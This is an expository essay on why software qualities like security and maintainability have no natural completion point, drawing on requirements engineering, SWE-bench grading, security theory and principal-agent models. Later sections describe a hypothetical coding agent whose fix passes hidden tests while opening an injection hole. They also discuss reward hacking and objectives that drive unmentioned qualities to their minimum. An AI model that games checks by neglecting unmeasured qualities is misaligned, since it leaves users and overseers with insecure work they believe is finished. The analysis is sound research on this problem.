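# Non-functional requirements and why they have no natural completion point

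## What non-functional requirements are, and what a bounded task checks

In software engineering, requirements are the conditions that a system has to meet. A functional requirement states what the system must do in response to given inputs. For example, when a customer places an order, a shop's website must send a confirmation email. Non-functional requirements are all the others, which concern how well the system works or the limits within which it has to work. The website should keep customers' addresses away from strangers (security), respond quickly on a busy evening (performance), make sense to a first-time visitor (usability) and stay easy for its programmers to change (maintainability).

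Each of the four is a quality attribute, a property that a system has to some degree. The confirmation email either arrives or it doesn't, so a programmer who sees it arrive can close the job. But a team can keep making the code easier to change, so it has to decide for itself when to stop.

Projects use acceptance criteria to decide whether work is finished. Wiegers and Beatty (2013), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terms*, define these as the conditions a product must satisfy before a user, customer or other stakeholder accepts it. According to Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, an acceptance test assesses whether a system satisfies its requirements, and customers typically use one to decide whether to accept the system. In principle, this covers every requirement, including qualities. Agile teams, which build software in short cycles, use acceptance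 tests more narrowly. Wiegers and Beatty note that these teams use them to check whether a user story (a brief description of something a user wants to do) is fully and correctly implemented. Such a test is a functional check that passes or fails on whether the required behaviour occurs. This makes it a convenient completion condition, which is the stated test or limit at which a task counts as finished.

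### Glinz's four kinds of requirement

Engineers agree fairly well on what a functional requirement is but have never agreed on what a non-functional one is. In the conference paper *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Martin Glinz, a professor of informatics at Zurich, collected thirteen entries on the term from textbooks, standards, research papers and Wikipedia. Two of them, both standards of the engineering body IEEE, never define the term and only list categories such as performance and design constraints.

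The other eleven differ in ways that would change what a project writes down. Authors disagree on whether constraints count as properties of a system. Kotonya and Sommerville include restrictions on the development process, while an IEEE standard excludes schedules and costs. Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon treat non-functional requirements as global, applying to the whole system, but Jacobson, Booch and Rumbaugh allow local ones and classify most performance requirements that way. One doctoral thesis defines them as "behavioral" properties, the reverse of what most authors intend. Glinz suspects this was a mistake, and takes the fact that nobody caught it as a sign of how fuzzy the concept is.

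His own scheme starts from the concern behind a requirement, meaning the matter of interest that led someone to state it. He divides the requirements on a system into four classes:

- Functional requirements concern the system's behaviour: its reactions to inputs, and the functions and data needed to produce them.
- Performance requirements concern timing, speed, volume or throughput.
- Specific quality requirements concern qualities such as reliability, usability, security, portability and maintainability.
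- Constraints limit the possible solutions beyond what the other requirements already make necessary. A law may do this, or a customer who insists on a particular technology.

For readers who want to keep the old term, he then defines a non-functional requirement as anything in the last three classes. He rejects the common rule of thumb that functional means "what" and non-functional means "how", because it is too coarse. If you ask a particle physicist what a detector's software must do, one of the first answers will be that it must cope with the volume of data. That answers a "what" question, but it is a performance requirement.

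Performance has its own class because engineers broadly agree to measure it in time, volume, and volume per unit of time. Glinz writes that no generally agreed measures exist for any other quality attribute, so stakeholders must agree on how to measure one before a project can specify it. If they skip this step, the project's documents still contain a requirement for security or usability, but no one can tell when it has been met.

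### One security requirement in three wordings

In practice, the classification matters less than the wording. The same paper illustrates this with a company that wants to protect its customer data and can write this down in at least three ways.

A team can write the same security requirement in functional or non-functional form. If it writes that the system "shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data", all the definitions in Glinz's collection would make the requirement non-functional. Requiring that an unauthorized person's probability of getting at the data be smaller than 10⁻⁵ is more concrete but still non-functional. If the team instead writes that the database shall grant access only to users authorized by their user name and password, the requirement describes a reaction to an input. The usual definitions make it functional, although its purpose is the same. In real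 documents, many requirements filed as non-functional also describe behaviour.

In Glinz's scheme, all three sentences are security requirements because the same concern is behind each one. But readers can classify a sentence this way only if they know why it was written. A programmer who sees only the login rule, in a list of other rules about forms and databases, has good reason to treat it as one more function to build.

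The three wordings also need very different amounts of testing. For the login rule, a tester only needs to check that the right password opens the data and a wrong one does not. To support the probability figure with 95 per cent confidence from independent trials alone, a tester would need about 300,000 failed break-in attempts in a row, since (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ drops to 0.05 only at about that n. The trials would also have to resemble what real attackers do. No set of trials could establish that the system prevents all unauthorized access. The login rule is the easiest to check but guarantees the least, since a system can pass the login tests and still leave an unprotected backup copy on a public server.

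Glinz argues in *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (2005) that how someone can verify a requirement depends on how it is represented, whatever its subject.

| Form of the requirement | Example | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Operational: names actions or data | The system computes the sum of all applicable tax deductions | Review, test or formal verification |
| Quantitative: names a measurable property | The average response time is under one second | Measurement |
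| Qualitative: names a goal | The system is easy to use for casual users | No direct verification |
| Declarative: describes a required feature | The system runs on Linux | Review |

Security, usability and maintainability usually begin in the qualitative row. A project can check a goal such as "easy to use" only indirectly. Stakeholders can judge a prototype or the finished system. Engineers can break the goal into smaller ones, or derive metrics that, in Glinz's words, "(hopefully) are highly correlated" with it. These metrics count something in place of the quality itself, such as a complexity score for code or a checklist for security. The "hopefully" matters because, if the correlation is weak, a project can meet its target for the metric without achieving the goal.

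Glinz adds a second distinction, between hard and soft requirements. A system either satisfies a hard requirement or fails it, so the value of the work jumps from zero to one when it succeeds. A system can satisfy a soft requirement to varying degrees, and the value rises along an S-shaped curve with effort. For soft requirements, he recommends setting both a planned level and a minimum acceptable level. Functions are typically hard and qualities typically soft, but there are exceptions to both. A real-time control system may have a deadline it must never miss, and "monitor all essential events" is a function that a system can carry out more or less fully.

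### The current list of qualities

Engineers take the names of these qualities from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), now in its second edition. It sorts product quality into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, is about whether the product's functions meet its users' needs. The other eight are security, maintainability, performance efficiency, interaction capability, reliability, compatibility, flexibility and safety. Safety is new since the 2011 edition, and interaction capability has replaced usability, which now belongs to a companion standard about the results people get when they use a product.

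Some of the definitions are easier to turn into a test than others. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), which adopts the international text unchanged, defines performance efficiency by reference to "specified time and throughput parameters", so a project that has specified them can measure against them. Security includes defence against the attack patterns of malicious actors, and maintainability is the capability of a product to be modified "by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". The attackers and maintainers may not be present when a customer accepts the product. In the standard's table of whom each characteristic affects, maintainability is the only one with a marked influence on the people who maintain the system and none on its primary users. A customer who tries the product before paying for it is a primary user, and could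 use every screen without learning how long the next change will take.

### Bounded tasks

The question of when work is finished also arises when people give tasks to AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model of advanced AI as many services, each performing tasks for a client. Earlier discussions had often pictured a single agent pursuing open-ended goals in the world. Services typically aim to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text, however much it knows about the world.

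Drexler writes that a conventional objective limits its purpose, its scope of action, the resources allocated to it and the side-effects it may have. The argument for safety is that strong optimization for such an objective narrows a system, provided that the objective also penalizes resource use and effects outside the task. Capacities that the task does not need incur a penalty, so optimization tends to remove them, much as a race car has no room for passengers.

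A bounded task doesn't need a formal specification. Nobody has formally defined what it means to translate a language, and Drexler points out that the training data, objective functions and resource limits define the task implicitly. Drexler also doesn't expect clients to list every side effect they would mind. Predictive models of human approval and disapproval are supposed to supply many of the missing constraints, and development includes feedback from use and later upgrades.

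From here on, "bounded task" has a slightly narrower meaning: a task given to an AI system with a fixed scope, limited time and resources, and a completion condition. The scope and resource limits come from Drexler's account, and the completion condition comes from software practice, where it is usually a set of functional checks.

### How hidden tests grade a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a programming task. The usual way to grade one comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built its tasks from work human programmers had already done. *SWE-bench* collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject, from twelve popular open-source Python projects. It kept merged changes that resolved a reported issue, such as a bug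 or feature request, and also altered the project's tests. It then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines of code. It has to produce a patch, a file of edits. The grader applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which the agent could not see while working. *UTBoost* (2025) gives the standard labels for the two groups of hidden tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check the new behaviour. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the old behaviour still works. Every task has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, and 40 per cent have two or more. Tasks also have a median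 of 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A task counts as resolved if all its tests pass.

The original paper's grading method is still in use, though its scores, where the best model resolved under 2 per cent of the issues, are now only of historical interest. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) applies the same method to Python and Java projects, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes a family of successors with longer and harder tasks. OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the benchmark for tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, since either could make the grader reject a correct solution. A solution still counts as correct if it behaves correctly.

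Hidden tests are a serious check because an agent cannot write its patch to fit them, and it fails the task if it breaks an old feature. They can even cover a quality attribute, if the issue was about a slow function or a security hole and the programmer who fixed it wrote a test for that. Otherwise, the benchmark does not grade these qualities. The maintainers who merged the original change could have rejected it for being unreadable or unsafe, but the benchmark reuses their tests and includes no such review.

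Suppose users of the shop's website report that they cannot log in with an email address. An agent fixes this by inserting whatever the customer types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. The new test for logging in with an email address passes, and so do the old tests for logging in with a user name. The grader marks the issue as resolved, even though an attacker can now get at the customer data.

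An example like this proves only that the outcome is possible, and it leaves the cause open. The cause may be a specification failure, where the quality is missing because nobody said it was required, and a better brief would fix it. Or it may be a capability failure, where the agent could not have produced the quality even when asked. Evidence is needed on how often AI systems that pass the functional checks on a bounded task still leave security, maintainability, usability or performance poor, and on which of the two failures causes this.

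## Theory: why security, maintainability, usability and performance have no finishing line

A functional check works well as a completion condition because someone has decided in advance what counts as a pass, a trial shows whether the behaviour occurs, and the team can run that trial before handing the work over. Security, maintainability, usability and performance each lack at least one of these properties. It matters which one is missing, because a team can set a missing threshold itself but cannot obtain evidence that does not exist yet.

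| Quality | No agreed threshold | No decisive observation | Evidence arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Partly: the project must choose which attackers to resist | Yes: an attack refutes the claim, but nothing confirms it | Yes: attacks and new methods come after delivery |
| Maintainability | Yes | Yes, at the time of delivery | Yes: the next changes are the evidence |
| Usability | Yes, until the team names users and tasks | No, once it has named them | Partly: the users change |
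| Performance | Yes, until someone picks a limit and a load | No, for a stated load, if the team measures enough runs | Partly: the load changes |

A requirement lacks a threshold when nobody has agreed how much of the quality is enough. It lacks a decisive observation when no test the team could run would establish that the system has the quality. Evidence arrives late when the events that would settle the question happen after delivery.

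### Security: an attack refutes the claim and nothing confirms it

Suppose the shop's website has run for five years without a break-in. This does not prove that the site is secure, because the same thing would have happened if it had a security hole that nobody had found. Herley (2016) built a general argument on this ambiguity in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

Herley considers the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes, such as a theft of data, and asks how anyone could tell that a particular system belongs to it. A theft would refute the claim that the system is secure, but no observation can confirm that claim, because the protection has to last into the future and there is no date by which an attack must come. For the same reason, no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, although an attack would confirm it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase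 password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it.

The same reasoning applies to security measures. Refuting the claim that every secure system must have some feature would require finding a secure system without it, and nobody can identify a secure system by observation. New attacks can therefore add to a team's list of required measures, but no observation can remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who follows it for 100 accounts, with random 40-bit passwords, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π. A team deciding when to stop can't observe that it has done enough or that it has done more than enough.

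One solution Herley considers is to write down a set of security goals, such as allowing only users with the right password to open customer data, and check that the system meets them. A team can do this check, but an attacker may still steal the data by a method nobody thought of, even though the system met every goal. Teams usually respond by adding the new attack to the list, and so concede that meeting the list was never their true aim.

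Mathematical proof has a similar limit, because a proof about security starts from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. In the late 1990s, the US standards agency NIST ran a competition to choose a new encryption standard, and one candidate, DFC, came with a form of "provable" security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the proofs covered some kinds of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of DFC. Its designers accepted that such proofs are not a cure-all outside their domain, but still saw some value in them. Herley also sees value in proofs, because a proof that a method is sufficient can be all that anyone needs when a property is vital.

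A more modest claim is that a measure improves security, even if it doesn't complete it. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't. But if the two groups fare equally well, defenders can still argue that the measure matters only in rare events, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks, or that attackers may have found an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to see a difference. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference would count against it.

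His argument applies only to claims without an end date. If the shop's owners say only that nobody will break in before the end of 2027, observation can settle the matter by then, assuming they would notice a break-in. Adding a date is progress because it makes decisive evidence possible, but that evidence comes too late for a programmer who wants to close the task this week.

The argument also does not depend on a particular philosophy of science. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research. Herley takes no side on whether a claim must be refutable to count as science. His practical concern is that if a team wrongly accepts a measure as necessary, nothing it sees later will correct the mistake.

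Even the meaning of "secure" is open to dispute. The usual definition of information security requires confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Defining Information Security* objects that a time-lock protects a safe by making its contents unavailable. A project can settle such questions for its own system, but until it does, nobody can say what would count as meeting the requirement.

### How a security limit lapses while the code stays the same

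RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can split that number into its primes can read messages encrypted with it. Longer numbers are harder to split, so engineers state an RSA key's strength as its length in bits.

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number from a public series of challenges with help from the company's AI model, Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that this was the second record in 16 days. Before those two, the record of 829 bits had stood since 2020. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once). Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs.

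A project in 2021 might have required its keys to be longer than any number that anyone had publicly factored. A system with an 896-bit key would have met this requirement on 1 September 2026 but not on 19 September, even if nobody had changed the code. Few projects should have been relying on so short a key, and Ivezic notes that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach for conventional computers. However, Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with a data centre full of GPUs.

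The record also illustrates Herley's asymmetry. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check the claim that someone has broken the key almost instantly, by multiplying the primes and comparing the result with the challenge number. But no such calculation could have confirmed, a week earlier, that nobody was about to break it.

A joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, published on 5 December, describes a more troubling case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. RSA-896 was broken because an attack had become affordable, whereas the newly found weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Systems that depend on it were therefore already weaker than their designers believed when they passed their acceptance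 tests. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but have moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

For some data, a decryption method discovered later would do as much harm as one discovered now. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can store a message that nobody can read today and decrypt it once a method is found. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later.

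A team can't test for attacks that nobody has invented, but it can make its encryption easy to replace. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, recommends this after reviewing an attack on the standards intended to succeed RSA. At present the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach, but it implies that scaling up the standards would strengthen them more slowly than expected. Making encryption replaceable turns part of a security requirement into a maintainability requirement, because the system's safety then depends on how quickly its programmers can change it.

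### Why one run cannot settle information leaks or average speed

Testers usually judge a program one run at a time. They supply an input, look at what happens and mark the result as right or wrong. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) identifies a large class of requirements that cannot be checked this way, however many runs the testers examine.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a run as a trace, the sequence of states that the system goes through, and a system as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set P containing every acceptable trace. The system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so that every run is acceptable when judged alone. Access control is a trace property, so one run in which a stranger opens the customer data is enough to show that the system violates it. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, and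 the system satisfies it if T ∈ H.

Secrecy shows why the extra layer is necessary. Take three small programs that each hold a secret bit and print a public one:

| Program | Prints when the secret is 0 | Prints when the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Programs A and C each print a fixed bit whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. Program B reveals the secret completely, but its two runs also occur in the harmless programs, the run with secret 0 in A and the run with secret 1 in C. Any rule that judges each run on its own and accepts both A and C must therefore accept B. A tester can catch the leak only by comparing two runs of B and seeing that the public output changes with the secret.

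Mean response time behaves the same way. Suppose the shop requires a mean below one second over all runs, and one run takes 30 seconds. If the other 99 runs take 0.2 seconds each, the mean is about half a second and the system passes. If there are only nine other runs of 0.2 seconds, the mean is over three seconds and the system fails. Whether the system passes therefore depends on the other runs as well as the slow one. If the one-second limit applied to each run separately, the requirement would be a trace property, and the slow run alone would show that the system fails it.

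As Clarkson and Schneider point out, a system taken as a whole still either satisfies such a secrecy policy or doesn't. In 2009 they had no complete method for verifying every hyperproperty, but researchers have since developed a range of tools. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for stating these requirements, and algorithms for checking and monitoring systems against them and for building systems that meet them. With a precise model of a system and a precise policy, an engineer may be able to determine whether the system leaks information, which ordinary test runs could not establish. The result covers only the leaks that the model represents.

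### Performance depends on a chosen limit and on the load

Performance comes closest of the four to having a finishing line, because engineers agree on the units and can measure it. But someone has to choose the limit, and the measurement depends on how busy the system is.

The simplest textbook model of a queue makes the second point precise. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, a single server handles them at an average rate μ, and the mean response time is 1/(μ − λ). A server that can handle 100 requests a second takes 0.02 seconds on average when 50 arrive each second, 0.1 seconds when 90 arrive, and one second when 99 arrive. If the limit is half a second, code that passes under normal traffic can fail when a sale brings in more requests.

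A project can deal with this by writing the load into the requirement, for example a response within half a second at 90 requests a second. Engineers can then generate that load and measure enough runs to determine whether the system passes or fails. They can't measure whether 90 was the right figure, because it is a forecast about customers. The half-second limit is a judgement about customers' patience and what the shop will pay for faster machines.

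### Usability depends on who is using the system, and for what

ISO 9241-11, the international standard on usability, defines usability relative to specified users, goals and context of use, and the word has no fixed meaning without them. The shop's order page serves both first-time visitors and clerks who type in telephone orders all day. A visitor benefits from an explanation at each step, while a clerk on the eightieth order wants every field on one screen and no explanations. A change that helps one can slow the other down, and no fact about the page determines whose time matters more.

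Once the team has chosen, it needs fairly few observations. Suppose it wants 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of first-time visitors can place an order without help. It is enough for 29 visitors in a row to succeed, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The same calculation gave about 300,000 failed attempts for the break-in requirement, because the shop accepts a much lower rate of successful break-ins than of failed orders. A random sample of attempts is also much weaker evidence of what attackers will achieve, because they search for the one path that will work, whereas visitors don't search for the one path through the page on which they will fail.

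The 29 visitors have to resemble the shop's customers. If the shop opens in another country, or most of its customers switch to phones, the old result no longer applies to the people who use the page.

### Maintainability concerns changes that nobody has requested

Suppose two programmers each build the part of a shop's website that displays prices. One writes the dollar sign and two decimals into the code at each of the forty points where a price appears. The other sends every price through one shared function. Customers see the same pages, and both versions pass the same tests. If the shop later sells in yen, the first version needs forty edits and the second needs one. If the shop instead keeps selling in dollars but wants prices to look different on every page, the shared function may make that change harder.

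So the value of each design depends on future requests, which the programmers must guess. Experienced reviewers can guess well, but at delivery their opinion is still a forecast. Testing it would require seeing how much work the next change takes.

Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why users keep requesting changes. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), he distinguished programs that solve a completely specified problem, which are finished when they match their specification, from programs that people use in their daily work. Introducing a program of the second kind changes the work, and people then want something else from the program. Lehman's law of continuing change states that such a program must keep changing or become less and less useful. His law of increasing complexity adds that the changes make its structure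 more complex unless somebody works to prevent this.

These are generalisations from a handful of large systems, so calling them "laws" overstates the evidence. If they hold even roughly, maintainability can't stay finished. Even if a team managed to measure it and was satisfied with the result, the team would go on adding features, each of which might make the next one harder to add.

### Stopping when the result is good enough

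When no test can show that the work is finished, people have to decide when to stop. Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon built that decision into a software design method in *Representing and Using Nonfunctional Requirements* (1992). They treated a quality as what researchers now call a softgoal, a goal with no clear-cut criterion of success. They borrowed the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A design satisfices a softgoal if it meets the goal within acceptable limits.

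Engineers using the method first break a broad goal such as "keep customer data secure" into narrower ones, such as keeping the data confidential and keeping it accurate. They then link each possible design decision to the goals it helps or harms. For example, asking customers for a code from their phone at every login helps confidentiality but harms ease of use. The engineers work upwards from their chosen decisions, marking each goal as satisficed, denied or undetermined, and must use judgement where the links conflict. The resulting diagram records why the team stopped where it did, so a critic can challenge a particular link, but it does not define what counts as "acceptable".

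Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, had described a similar predicament in social policy. They contrasted the "tame" problems of science with the "wicked" problems of planners, which they said have no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation knows when the job is done, but someone planning a city's housing can always try to do better, and stops because money, time or patience runs out. Rittel and Webber also thought that wicked problems have no final test, because a plan's consequences keep appearing for years.

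The comparison with policy problems fits some software qualities better than others. Rittel and Webber held that policy problems have no definitive description, and that a society with differing values has no undisputed public good. The conflict between the shop's clerks and its visitors is a mild case of this, but a half-second limit at a stated load is not. Programmers can also often withdraw a bad change the same afternoon, whereas planners can rarely undo a motorway. Security is the exception, since withdrawing the change doesn't bring back stolen data.

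### How a quality can belong to no single task

Projects divide their work into tasks and check each one when it is finished, which can miss problems with a quality of the whole system, such as security. Suppose an online shop has one programmer write the message for a wrong password and another write the message for an unknown email address. The first writes "Please check your password" and the second writes "Login failed". Either message would be harmless if the website used it in both cases. Because the messages differ, a stranger can type in email addresses and learn which belong to customers.

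A reviewer who looks at either task alone will find nothing wrong, because the leak is a difference between two runs and each programmer wrote only one of them. Speed can go wrong in a more ordinary way. If six features each add a tenth of a second to a page, each may pass its own test while the page misses its half-second limit.

Clarkson and Schneider describe another problem that can arise when programmers turn a specification into code. Programmers usually start with a loose specification and fill in the details, which reduces the range of behaviours allowed. This is safe for a trace property, because if every run that the specification permits is acceptable, so is every run of a program that permits only some of them. But it can break secrecy. In their example, a system may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. The set of values it might print is the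 same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A programmer can then write a version that always prints the secret bit, which the specification allows but the policy forbids. Someone given the specification without the policy could therefore implement it exactly as written and still violate the policy.

### Functional correctness is never fully tested either

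A sceptic may reply that functions have no finishing line either. The shop's tax calculation has to be right for every possible order, and testers can only try a few. One wrong total disproves the claim that the calculation is correct, but no number of right totals can prove it, so Herley's asymmetry applies here even without an attacker.

The objection is correct, and it rules out the simplest version of the thesis, that tests can prove functions but not qualities. Passing the functional checks ends a task because people have agreed that it does. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims of security should improve through counterexamples, much as the philosophers Popper and Lakatos thought scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. Software functions also improve this way, through bug reports.

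A sample of tests is better evidence that software meets a functional requirement than a non-functional one. If the tax calculation is right for a thousand typical orders, it will probably be right for most of next week's, and an error in some strange combination of goods will affect only the few customers who buy it. A security hole is dangerous even if only strange input triggers it, because an attacker can search for that input and use it repeatedly. Maintainability is even harder to test, because it depends on future change requests that testers can't try today. Usability lacks an agreed right answer. The tax rule sets the correct total for each order, so anyone who sees a wrong total can recognise it, but two sensible people may watch the same customer use the same page and disagree about whether it is usable enough.

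### A chosen threshold does give a stopping point

The other objection is that a team can always choose a threshold. It can require half-second responses at 90 requests a second, or 29 successful visitors in a row, and stop work when the system meets that requirement. These conditions are as definite as any functional check, and a bounded task could include them.

This answer is nearly complete for performance, because the team measures what it cares about. It is almost as complete for usability if the team has picked its users well. For maintainability, the team has to measure something else in place of future changes, and as Glinz warned, engineers can only hope that such a metric tracks the quality. For security, the team can confirm that the system meets the goals on its list, but meeting them may not keep thieves out, and an attack could reveal this at any time.

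Meeting a threshold therefore completes the task, but the system still needs the quality. A project can accurately report only that the system met a stated limit under stated conditions on a stated day. For the 896-bit key, that report would have been true on 1 September 2026 but of little use three weeks later. To keep its verdict current, the project has to schedule the next check, and someone has to treat that check as a separate task.

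## Theory: when checking one part of the work starves the rest

Security, maintainability, usability and performance are hard to confirm at delivery, so an employer usually finds it easier to reward employees for making a feature work than for making it good. Economists study this kind of problem with principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants work done and an agent, such as an employee, chooses how to do it.

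*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended these models to jobs with several parts. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each part of the job, and the total effort is a burden to the worker. The employer benefits from every part but sees only some measurements x, which equal the worker's effort plus random error. The wage is αx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α sets the strength of the reward. If all the parts draw on the same attention, a higher α for one part means the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the others, and so moves effort away from them. An employer who cannot measure a part of the job can encourage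 it only by weakening the reward for the parts that compete with it.

This can make it best to offer no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and a careless job is worthless however quickly it is done. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because any such bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. They assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

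They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This is harder to arrange in software, where the same lines of code make a login work and make it secure.

### Diversion and early stopping

Suppose a programmer has 10 units of effort for the shop's login page. Spending f units on function and q on quality produces a value of √f + √q. The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit spent on function adds 1 to the value, and the tenth adds only 0.16.

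| What the programmer does | Function | Quality | Unused | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the effort evenly | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Works only on function, because only function earns a reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Stops when function reaches a threshold of 5 units | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |

The programmer in the second row shifts effort from quality to function. The one in the third row stops early because the page has passed its functional check and further work earns nothing. Both leave the quality at zero, and neither would improve it with 20 units instead of 10.

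However, fixing the problem reduces the value of the function only for the programmer who diverts effort. If the employer persuades that programmer to move five units to quality, the function's value falls from 3.16 to 2.24, although the total rises. The programmer who stops early has five units to spare and can use them for quality without making the function worse.

Early stopping seems the more natural risk in a bounded task, since a pass/fail check gives no credit beyond a pass. But if the check is so hard that passing it takes all 10 units, nothing is left for quality and the result is the same as under diversion.

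### What happens to attributes that an objective leaves out

In this example, working only on function loses 29 per cent of the possible value. The loss can be much larger if neglect does more damage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract that does not cover every contingency. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how bad the outcome can get when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective.

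The model describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot increases that objective as far as the constraint allows.

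Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve its objective further, so the process would not have converged.

The second theorem is about how much utility the person loses. It requires that, for any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the robot will push utility below any given level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee fails without the condition.

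The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In the paper's plots, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and it ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the objective includes.

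The assumption about lowest values is plausible for security, because the theft of every customer's data could cost the shop more than the login page ever earned. The assumption of endless improvement doesn't fit a single bounded task well. Once every test passes, a coding agent gains nothing by making the code less secure, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will, but the tests also give it no reason to make the code secure. Training fits this assumption better, because developers keep adjusting a model over thousands of tasks and there is nearly always another failing test.

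Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. Coding benchmarks that test old behaviour check that existing functions stay constant, but usually not non-functional qualities. The second is for the person to revise the objective periodically to name the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

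### When neglect does not follow

All these results assume that the two kinds of work compete for effort, and often they don't. For example, a programmer can paste a customer's input straight into a database command or pass it separately as data. Passing it separately blocks the attack described earlier, and takes no extra effort for a programmer in the habit of doing it. That programmer can spend all 10 units on function and still protect the login page against that attack.

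Work on function can also improve quality directly. Suppose that programmers have to tidy the code to get the page working, so that each unit spent on function does as much for quality as half a unit spent on quality. Putting all 10 units into function then produces √10 + √5, or 5.40, which is the best possible result. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise argue that when one kind of effort makes the other easier, the employer should strengthen the reward for the part it can measure.

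Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They argue that such spillovers reduce underinvestment in unmeasured qualities but do not eliminate it if the correlation is imperfect. In the example above, however, half a unit of spillover is enough to eliminate it.

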